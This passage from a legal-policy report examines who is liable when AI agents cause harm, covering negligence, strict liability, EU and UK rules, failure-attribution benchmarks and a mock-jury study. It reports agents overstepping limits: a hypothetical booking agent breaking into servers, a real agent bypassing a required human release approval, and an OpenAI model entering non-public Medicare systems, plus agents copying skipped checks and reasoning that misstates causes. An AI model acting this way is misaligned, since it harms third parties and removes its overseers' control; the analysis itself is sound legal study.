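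A better contract would require Y to run a fixed set of tests every week and send the distributor all the results, so that Y could not avoid reporting a problem by not testing for it. The distributor would also have to name someone to read the results and give that person the power to stop the pipeline. Both companies would know more about their own failures, so a lawyer asked only to reduce their liability might well advise against signing.

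## Negligence and strict liability as routes that need no combined knowledge

A company that tests its agents less, or asks its vendors fewer questions, leaves a court fewer facts to treat as known to the company. This helps the company little in a negligence case, because the court considers what a careful company would have found out. Under strict liability, even whether the company was careful is mostly irrelevant. An injured patient will therefore usually do better with one of these claims than with one that relies on combining what several people or agents knew.

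### The four parts of a negligence claim

The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that the carelessness caused her loss, and that the loss was not too remote a consequence. IMDA's working group applied these requirements to a hypothetical case about an AI agent used as a personal assistant.

Alice gets the agent from a software company whose terms make her responsible for what it does and warn that it may act unexpectedly. She tells it to ask her before any sensitive action. She then instructs it to enrol her in a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with a cloud provider, but the provider's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into its servers. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs the provider money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers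 lose money to identity theft. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

In Singapore, whether anyone owed the victims a duty depends on whether harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides were close enough in law, and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The group generally agreed that harm was foreseeable. It was less sure about closeness, because if a software company owes a duty to a cloud provider it has never dealt with, it seems to owe one to the whole world. The argument for closeness was that software companies intend to sell at scale and people already expect them to fix security flaws.

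The patient in the medicine case is better placed, because courts recognise duties to prevent bodily injury much more readily than duties to prevent financial loss. A distributor that supplies hospitals plainly has patients in mind, and so does vendor Y if it sold its agent for summarising safety notices about medicines. But the company that trained the language model inside Y's agent may never have thought about medicines.

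Whether a company was careless depends largely on what it controlled. The group would expect a model developer to train its model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and to tell customers where those safeguards are weak. It would expect the company that builds the agent to test for the same failures and give users a way to approve the agent's actions. In the medicine pipeline, Y should have measured how often its agent drops a contamination notice. The distributor should have asked Y for that figure or compared some summaries with the original notices itself. Neither company could easily excuse itself by saying that nobody there knew about the omissions, because Sun and colleagues have published results on this kind of omission.

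Members disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some would hold developers responsible only for general risks, such as invented facts and leaked data, because they cannot anticipate every use of a model. Others replied that developers have the most control over how a model behaves and should do the most. It was also hard to say how much to expect of Alice, since watching the agent all night would have defeated the purpose of having it enroll her in the class.

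An approval step may not be enough either. The group heard about a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. An operator that relies on human approval should at least test whether its agent can bypass it.

To prove causation, the claimant normally has to show that she would not have been injured if the defendant had been careful. This requirement can defeat a claim against Alice, because her agent noted the instruction to ask first and went ahead anyway. Assuming the recorded reasoning is accurate, a better-worded instruction would probably have changed nothing. In a long pipeline, working out whose failure made the difference can be slow and expensive.

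The last requirement is that the defendant could have foreseen the *type* of harm, though not necessarily how it would come about. The group's example was a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. On this reasoning, an agent's strange behaviour is often no defence. But the result depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. "Financial loss" is much easier to foresee than "loss from a break-in by a booking assistant".

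Some members went further and argued that any behaviour by an agent is foreseeable, because everyone in the industry knows agents behave unpredictably. That goes too far, since knowing that something odd may happen gives a company little idea of what to guard against. Break-ins, however, are now a known risk. Since the group finished its work in May 2026, Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its Claude models, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, as Stanciuc (2026) mentions in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A developer would find it harder today to call Alice's case unforeseeable.

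The group accepted that the break-in might have happened even though everyone in the case took reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the losses with the cloud provider and its customers.

### The UK statement of July 2026

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts, so lawyers have paid close attention to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026, although it does not bind any court. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce's chairman is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who described HSBC's failings as negligence rather than dishonesty.

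The taskforce thinks that existing negligence law can deal with most cases. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That exception is important. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the developer of a narrow tool, such as one for reading medical scans, may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool makes errors which radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses that it could not foresee. In version 2, this suggests that Y is more likely to be liable than the developer of Y's language model.

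The taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to owe a duty if it sends out updates to fix safety problems. This seems to reward developers for leaving those problems unfixed, but A&O Shearman's lawyers think the incentive is weak, because a developer that fails to update its software may be careless if a court finds a duty anyway, and because unrepaired software injures more people.

Although nobody is vicariously liable for an AI, the taskforce pointed out that some organisations owe a *non-delegable duty*, meaning they remain responsible for protecting someone even if they give the work to an outsider. Employers owe this duty to their staff, and hospitals owe it to their patients. In the taskforce's example, a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust may have to pay even though it took all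 reasonable steps, but it can then ask a court to make the developer contribute.

The law is less clear if the developer was careful too. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the general rule as making the organisation liable for the outsider's negligence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the taskforce's conclusion more broadly, as covering harm from AI that the organisation had a duty to prevent. On the narrower reading, a non-delegable duty helps the patient only if somebody was careless, while on the broader one it comes close to strict liability.

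In the medicine case, the hospital owes this duty more clearly than the distributor. If the hospital relied on the distributor to check batches for safety, a court might treat the checking as part of the patient's care and hold the hospital responsible for careless checking. The argument is weaker if the hospital only bought medicine from a supplier, as every hospital must.

The taskforce also discussed *material contribution to damage*, a principle for cases where several parties were careless but the ordinary test of causation clears all of them. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin recount its example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by an AI system. Each carelessly discharges the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. The ordinary test may work here, because the river would have stayed below the threshold if either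 plant had held back its waste. It fails more clearly with three plants where any two are enough to cause the damage, because the damage would still have happened if any one of them had held back its waste.

Suppose three vendors' agents in a pipeline each shorten a contamination notice, and any two of the edits are enough to remove the warning. No single vendor's carelessness is then necessary or sufficient for the harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why a court could not hold each vendor liable for materially contributing to it. Courts have mostly used this principle of material contribution for industrial disease and medical negligence, although the Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. Every vendor must have been careless, so a court would combine the effects of their wrongs without needing to combine what they knew.

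The taskforce's view is that deceit still depends on a person's state of mind. A&O Shearman reports that somebody must have known the statement was false, disbelieved it or been reckless about whether it was true, and must have intended others to rely on it. Nobody needs to have read the particular statement, but people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the AI's objectives or limits or in deploying it. A manager who knew that agent 3's certificates were often false could therefore be liable for deceit without having seen the one for batch 114. In version 2 nobody had any such knowledge, so the hospital would have to claim for negligent misstatement. The taskforce thinks a court is likely to treat a chatbot's words as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A certificate issued in the distributor's name is a much clearer case.

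### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The excuse comes from a general rule of American injury law, under which a careless defendant can escape liability if an independent event caused the harm. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature raised the concern that a court might treat an AI's own decision as such an event. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had used the argument successfully. Its one example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

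TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI behaved. The legislature then made clear that defendants keep every other defence. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault.

The ban is therefore quite narrow. In version 2, Y cannot defend itself by saying that its agent dropped the notice on its own. It can still use the same test results and logs to prove that no careful company would have expected the agent to drop such a notice. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly wrote that the bill ensures there is "a legal entity held to account". That overstates its effect, because the patient must still prove that one of the companies was careless.

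### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

A patient may know that software failed but be unable to show what its developer did wrong. American courts already help victims of defective goods with this problem. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, a jury can infer that the car was defective, even if nobody has identified the faulty part.

Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar rule for negligence claims against developers of general-purpose AI models. Under this "malfunction doctrine", a claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, or if it clearly fell short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

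The break-in at the cloud provider fits the first situation well. Ramakrishnan would also extend developers' duties to financial and emotional harm if a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which could help the provider show that it was owed a duty. Agent 2's omission resembles a clerk's mistake more than a crime, so the patient would have to rely on legitimate expectations. That would be fairly easy if the developer had advertised the model for handling safety notices, but harder if it were a general-purpose model, because most users know that these often leave things out of summaries.

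The rule is hard to move from products to negligence because a defect does not prove that the developer was careless. Brakes that fail on a new car are almost certainly defective, but a model may break the law even if its developer took all reasonable care, because nobody yet knows how to prevent such behaviour completely. Inferring negligence is fairest where careful developers usually avoid the failure in question. A developer could then rebut the inference by producing its test records, which the claimant would otherwise struggle to obtain.

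Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because a court deciding negligence can consider a model's benefits to people who never pay its developer. Developers that had to pay for every harm but kept only part of the benefit might hold back useful models. But he warns that the threat of any lawsuit discourages developers from investigating risks and publishing what they find. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

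### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. A correction to the original text changed the date from 9 December.

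The directive treats software as a product, which settles an old dispute. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the directive covers software on a computer, inside a device or in the cloud. It also expressly names AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. The injured person must prove a defect, an injury or other covered damage, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

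The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the main manufacturer put it there or agreed to its inclusion. A language model can be a component of an agent, and an agent can be a component of a larger system. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

Strict liability is more complicated for operators. In Januschewsky's opinion, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become its manufacturer. The same is presumably true of a medicine distributor that rents agents from X and Y. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes a business that develops a product for its own use, so a distributor that built its own pipeline might be strictly liable for it without having sold it to anyone.

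The directive covers death and bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes, as well as purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause. The directive would not change who bears those losses.

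The EU's strict liability rule would also do little for the victims in Alice's case. The cloud provider lost business income. Its customers lost money after their documents leaked, but the leak did not destroy or corrupt any data. Unless one of them suffered a recognised psychological illness, the rule would give them nothing, and they would have to prove negligence instead.

Claimants get help with evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, and Reed Smith notes that the defendant may also have to compile and explain them in an understandable form. A defendant that refuses can expect the court to presume that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, and Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult,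 the claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the *development risk defence*, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is what anyone could have known at the time, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no defence. Finland does not allow the defence, and Hungary limits it for medicines used as instructed.

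Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a late country may have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

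The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make *negligence* claims about AI easier. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI did, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the idea. Socialists and Greens wanted a new law, and a Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates what companies must do before anything goes wrong, and gives an injured person no general right to compensation.

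### When one of the companies cannot pay

If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim may claim the whole loss from any one of them. English courts apply the same rule to companies whose separate carelessness causes a single injury. Under the alternative, several liability, each company owes only its own share.

Suppose the patient in version 2 loses 1,000,000. A court finds the distributor 50% responsible because it never checked a summary, Y 30% responsible because its agent dropped the notice, and X 20% responsible because it buried the notice in a long record. Y, a small start-up, is insolvent.

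Under several liability, the patient receives 500,000 from the distributor and 200,000 from X. She cannot recover Y's 300,000, so she bears 30% of the loss although she did nothing wrong. Under joint and several liability, she receives the full 1,000,000 and can demand all of it from X, which can then ask the distributor to contribute.

How much X gets back depends on how the court treats the 300,000 that Y can't pay. The court could divide it between the two solvent companies in proportion to their responsibility, which is 5 to 2. The distributor then bears 500,000 + 5/7 of 300,000, or about 714,286, and X bears 200,000 + 2/7 of 300,000, or about 285,714. If the court lets X recover only the distributor's original 50%, X bears half of the total loss.

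| Who bears the loss | Several liability | Joint and several, Y's share divided 5 to 2 | Joint and several, X pays first and recovers only 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributor | 500,000 | 714,286 | 500,000 |
| Vendor X | 200,000 | 285,714 | 500,000 |
| Vendor Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column seems harsh on X, which did not choose Y and may never have heard of it. The distributor chose Y and could have asked whether Y was insured, which is a good reason to make the distributor pay most of Y's share. It does not justify leaving the patient to bear that share.

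California combines the two systems. Companies at fault are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If 600,000 of the patient's loss were for economic losses and 400,000 for pain and suffering, she would receive the 600,000 and 70% of the rest, or 880,000 in all.

Companies can change these results among themselves by contract, but they cannot change what they owe the patient. The directive expressly lets a manufacturer promise not to claim against a small software company whose component caused the damage. A well-advised start-up will ask for that promise. If the manufacturer agrees, it will bear the start-up's share even if the start-up is solvent.

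### Arguments over strict liability

IMDA's group disagreed over whether to make companies strictly liable for harm caused by AI agents. Members in favour argued mainly that victims would otherwise need experts and money to trace a failure through training, design and deployment. Under strict liability, the victim is paid first and the companies then dispute the cause among themselves. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to limit what an agent can do. One suggestion was to name a single company that must always pay first, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the victim, and let it recover the money from the others.

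Opponents of strict liability worried that it would have no limits. Courts have traditionally reserved it for defective goods and dangerous things, as in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. A reservoir can damage only the land its water reaches, whereas an agent with internet access can do very different kinds of damage in many places at once. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled water escaping from a reservoir, but others did not want to class all agents as dangerous. The members included lawyers from OpenAI, Meta and Google, although none of them spoke for their employers.

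Strict liability still rewards safety work that prevents accidents. A company whose agents drop one notice in ten thousand will pay far less over the years than one whose agents drop one in fifty. Another objection was that strict liability treats companies that invested in safety the same as those that didn't, but it does so only after an accident. The objection is stronger where safety work doesn't reduce the number of accidents, though it is hard to see the purpose of such work.

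Users may also become careless if someone else always pays. This is a fair concern about Alice, who can limit what her agent does, but not about the patient, who never used an agent and could not have protected herself by being more careful.

Strict liability also weakens a company's incentive to stay ignorant of its agents' faults. In a negligence case, a test report showing that an agent drops notices can be the best evidence against the company that commissioned it. A company that is liable whether or not it was careless loses less by testing, and may save money by finding the fault early. It still has some reason not to keep records that connect its software to an injury.

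The group discussed compromises such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping damages, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The EU has in effect limited it by type of loss. This seems sensible, because bodily injuries are serious for the victim and reasonably easy for a company to insure, while the financial losses an agent causes can spread almost indefinitely. But it leaves people like the identity theft victims with only a negligence claim, which is harder to prove.

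### The medicine batch in versions 2 and 4

In version 2, the patient may not need to sue anyone over AI. The medicine was contaminated, so its manufacturer is strictly liable for her injury in the EU, and in Britain under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The agents matter if the manufacturer is insolvent or wants other companies to share the cost.

Her negligence claim against the distributor is strong. The distributor certified that there was no open notice, although it couldn't see X's records and apparently didn't check Y's summaries. Y was probably careless too, unless it tested its agent properly and warned the distributor about the remaining errors. X may have done nothing wrong if it recorded the notice clearly and passed it on. None of these findings depends on whether anybody knew about batch 114.

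Strict liability for Y's agent depends on the country. English law does not yet offer it, because the 1987 Act is unlikely to cover software that is not part of a physical product (Whittaker, 2026, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*), though the Law Commission plans to review this. In the EU, Y's agent is a product, and an agent sold to summarise safety notices is hardly as safe as people are entitled to expect if it leaves them out. Carelessness by the distributor would not reduce what Y owes the patient.

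Y's best defense would be that its agent supplied only information. In 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that dangerous advice in a health column did not make a printed newspaper defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product. But the patient's complaint is about the software that produced the summary, and if the software's makers could avoid liability because software produces information, covering software would have little effect. A court will have to decide how to distinguish information from the software that produces it.

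In version 4, if a standard pharmacy reference lists the reaction between the two substitutions, the distributor was probably careless not to have anyone compare them. Negligence is easier to prove than the criminal charge would be in Australia or Canada, because ordinary carelessness is enough. The UK taskforce's view that professionals may be negligent for *failing* to use AI could help her, because if competent distributors ran software that checks for dangerous combinations, this one should have too. A vendor of one of the agents might also be liable if it never told the distributor that the agent considers one ingredient at a time.

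Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule gives the patient much less, because every agent did what its makers had promised. Under the EU directive, a product can be defective even if it met its specification. A court must consider how the product will foreseeably interact with other products, and a substitution agent in a pharmacy will obviously work alongside other substitutions. The patient could bring this claim against whoever supplied the agents, or against the distributor if it built the pipeline for its own use.

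The outcome changes if no pharmacist or scientist could have known about the reaction. Nobody would have been careless, so a negligence claim would fail everywhere. California's AB 316 stops the companies from blaming the agents, but they could still argue, correctly, that the harm was unforeseeable. In most of the EU, the manufacturer of the pipeline could rely on the development risk defence. Finland does not allow that defence, so the patient might still recover her whole loss there if she persuaded a court that the pipeline was defective.

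## How to prove which agent and which company contributed

The patient in the medicine case can win in negligence without showing what anyone knew, but she has to show whose carelessness contributed to her injury. In version 2, the evidence is in three companies' records, if they kept any. A court can order the companies to disclose those records, but this will help her only if they include what the agents sent each other.

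### What a court needs from each handoff

| What the record should show | In version 2 | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and which version of it | Y's summarising agent, as it was that day | Whose software dropped the warning |
| What instructions it had | Y's standing instructions and the distributor's request | Whether someone had told it to leave things out |
| What data it received | X's record, with the notice about batch 114 | Whether the warning ever reached Y |
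| What it passed on | A summary without the notice | Where the warning disappeared |
| Who built it | Y, on another company's language model | Who may be liable for a defective product |
| Who ran it | Y, for the distributor | Who could have tested it or stopped it |

The patient needs records of both what Y's agent received and what it passed on, because the summary alone wouldn't show that anything was left out. If X kept no copy of what it sent, Y could also claim that the notice never arrived.

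Srinivasan proposes that regulators make companies log every handoff, including the agent that acted, the instructions it received, the output it produced and the developer that built it. She leaves out who ran the agent. Regulators should add this, because negligence claims often depend on it.

Engineers already have some of the tools to trace what each agent did. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording an agent's actions, tool calls and decision points. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol define how agents from different companies communicate. But these standards don't require anyone to keep logs, and Srinivasan writes that most exchanges between agents go unlogged and are hard to reconstruct later.

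Methods for identifying agents are less developed. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 with identity as one of its priorities, and a World Wide Web Consortium group is working on open standards for it. Srinivasan's second proposal is that every agent in a chain should have a verifiable identity that leads to its developer. Without one, even a perfect log is of little use, because it may attribute the summary to "agent 2" when nobody can find out whose agent that was. Such an identity would work like a car's number plate and have a similar limit, since a plate leads to the registered keeper even if someone else was driving.

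Her third proposal, rules on which developer pays when no human chose the chain, would affect how much evidence the patient needs. Dividing the loss according to fault would require the most evidence, because a court must compare the companies' mistakes. If each company were liable for the whole loss, the patient would only have to prove that one of them is liable. A presumption against the orchestrator's developer would leave it to that developer to produce the logs, which it can do more easily than a patient in hospital.

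Handoff logs don't show what people did or failed to do around the pipeline. If the distributor never compared a summary with the original notice, no agent will have recorded that.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

A pipeline's log can be too long for a person to read, so researchers have tried using AI models to find the mistake. The starting point was a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 runs in which a team of agents failed at a task. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), two agent systems using GPT-4o produced the runs, and each run has a label for the first decisive error. The tasks included browsing websites and reading spreadsheets, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). An algorithm assembled the team in 126 runs and people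 designed it in the other 58, a split that *StepFinder* (2026) also uses.

A researcher gives a model the log of a failed run and checks whether it names the same agent and step as the label. The simplest methods show the model the whole log at once, show it the log one step at a time, or repeatedly halve the log to narrow down where the error occurred.

In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported the best result until then at finding the exact step in the 126 runs. With Anthropic's Opus 5 model, the method found the right step in 55.2% of them and the right agent in 71.2%. When the same model read the runs step by step, it found the right step in 42.4% and the right agent in 54.4%. On the 58 runs by human-designed teams, the new method found the right step in only 29.3% and the right agent in 63.8%, compared with 72.4% for agents using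 a rival method called CHIEF.

These tools are therefore useful for deciding where to look. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a step-by-step method found the exact step in only 27.2% of all runs, but came within three steps in 60.9%. Narrowing the search this much could save an expert witness days of reading.

A civil claimant has to prove only that something is more likely than not. An accuracy of 71% doesn't by itself show that the tool is more likely than not to be right about batch 114, because it is an average over one collection of tasks. The tool would have one advantage in a lawsuit. *BLADE* (2026) and the study behind the August results both withheld the correct answer to each task, whereas the patient's lawyers know what the certificate should have said. But the lawyers would have to piece together logs from three companies, and those logs may have gaps.

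The benchmark's definition of the culprit is a bigger problem for lawyers. If several errors contributed to a failure, the benchmark treats the earliest as decisive. In the earlier example, where a court divided responsibility among the three companies, X had the smallest share, for burying the notice in a long record. But X made the earliest mistake, so a tool that worked perfectly would identify X. The tool could not identify the distributor, which had the largest share, because the missing check was not a step that any agent took.

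A newer and much larger collection, Who&When Pro, defines causes more carefully. According to *ReCast* (2026), Liu and colleagues made each of the collection's 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This method resembles the ordinary legal test of causation, but it also guarantees that every run contains a decisive error, whereas a real accident may not have one. Even so, *DeFA* notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

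Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* collected 100 failed runs from another benchmark and discarded 12 because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. If an investigator asks a tool to name the faulty agent in such a case, the tool may still name one.

### The agent's own explanation

After finding the step, an investigator will want to know why the agent took it. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may preserve it. In the Singapore group's example of the booking assistant that broke into a cloud provider, this text was the main reason to think that a clearer instruction from Alice would have made no difference.

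The text is weak evidence of why an agent acted. A language model generates its reasoning as it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that the reasoning mentions what caused the action. Y's agent might write that it left out "minor administrative items" when it dropped the notice because the notice came at the end of a very long record. A developer may also have trained the model to produce reasoning that people find sensible, which makes the text more persuasive without making it more accurate.

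Running the step again with one thing changed is more reliable. When Sun and colleagues restored the missing warnings to damaged handoffs, the forbidden actions stopped. Y could run its agent a few hundred times on X's original record and a few hundred times with the notice moved to the top. If the agent often dropped the notice in the first set and never in the second, the notice's position mattered, whatever the agent wrote at the time. A single rerun would prove little, because the agent can respond differently to the same input.

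Investigators can repeat an agent's step only if someone has kept the exact instructions, data and model version, and if the vendor can still run that version. A law on handoff logs should therefore require enough detail to repeat a step.

The written reasoning is still worth reading. If the agent wrote that the notice would delay a shipment, the investigator would have good reason to look for an instruction to put shipments first.

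### Harms without a decisive contributor

In version 4, two approved substitutions are dangerous only in combination. If an investigator reran the pipeline with either one removed, the patient would not be harmed, so both substitutions caused the injury in the ordinary legal sense. But because neither was a mistake, an investigator looking for the first decisive error would have to blame an agent that did what it should, or find nothing.

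The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report on failures of this general kind. The report warns that interactions between agents can produce failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". It divides systems into three tiers by how much common control there is over the agents. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents, as the distributor does in versions 1 and 4. In the second, several organisations work under agreed rules, as the companies in version 2 might if their contracts were good enough. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

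The tiers help separate two situations that look alike in a log. In version 4, no agent made an error, but the distributor controlled both agents and could have added a check on the combination, so it may still have been careless. On the open internet, a harmful combination might involve agents whose owners had never heard of each other, and perhaps no company could have added the check. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk, and they accept that nobody can currently act on some of them.

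Better logs will not always expose such combinations. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that harmful coordination between agents may look the same as harmless conversation, even to someone who can read every message. They focus mainly on secret collusion and attacks, and say they are anticipating threats that are not yet common. Version 4 is easier, since the log would show both substitutions and a pharmacist might recognise the danger. In either situation, the rule on material contribution, which can make several careless companies liable for one injury, helps only if somebody was careless.

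Agents can also change each other's behaviour. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that an agent can adapt to what other agents do, and that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next.

Suppose that X's agent marks some notices as checked without reading them, and the orchestrator accepts this. Y's agent sees this and starts doing the same. It skips a notice about batch 114, and that leads to the injury. Y's agent probably would have read the notice if X's agent had read its own. The company that runs the orchestrator let the two agents see each other's work. An investigator can call any of these the cause, but looking for a single faulty agent would hide how the behaviour spread.

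A vendor accused of negligence will want to show that its agent passed every test, but this defence is weaker because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among other agents. A court should ask whether the vendor tested the agent alongside others.

### How jurors share out the blame

An American jury may have to turn this evidence into percentages of fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this when an AI appears to be partly at fault. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four accidents. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

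The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company providing it (the researchers call it the "deployer") and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and answered a third time with a calculator showing the result.

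About 36% blamed the AI itself in at least one accident. This had little to do with whether they thought AI systems had minds. They blamed the AI much more often in the two accidents where the provider had contributed to the harm.

Three participants gave identical first answers about a case in which an editor put an author's manuscript into an AI system, which leaked it. They then dealt with the AI's 15% in different ways. The last column assumes a loss of 100,000 and a rule that deducts the victim's share.

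| | Victim | Provider | User | AI | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | 90,000 |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | 88,000 |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | 75,000 |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the provider. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the provider's, although the facts had not changed.

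The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the provider ought to absorb all of that share, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. If participant B's approach is acceptable, blame leaked in only 27%. The lower figure is safer to rely on because American courts commonly divide an insolvent defendant's share in proportion. Still, participant B's method costs the author 2,000 for reasons unrelated to what the author did.

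The third stage tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim paid. Some American states give a victim nothing if her own share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 50%, and some make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share is above a certain level. Learning about such a rule made participants 3.9 percentage points more likely, on average, to end on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim. Only 10 of the 258 answers participants gave after learning one of these rules crossed the threshold.

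Those who crossed the compensation threshold and gave a reason never mentioned the money. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be compensated, and repeated the reasons given for 50% almost word for word. People's stated reasons, like an AI agent's, can evidently leave out what changed the decision.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that careless providers and users of AI should each be liable for the victim's whole loss. That would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

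California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI in court, but a juror can still blame the AI and then shift its share of the blame to the wrong person. Instructing the jury that companies are responsible for their own software might reduce this error, but the study did not test such an instruction. Its participants also answered alone, without jury discussion, and judged one AI system at a time. With three agents in a pipeline, jurors would have more blame to shift and more companies to shift it to.

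### The breach of the Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how hard it can be to establish the facts even with one company's AI and one victim. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has an online portal for Medicare statistics. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of it. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was supposed to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

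Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November make it possible to date much of what followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- **19 June:** the agent gets into the portal at about four or five in the morning.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of earlier runs.
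- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. Nobody there notices.
- **11 September:** the agency's security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
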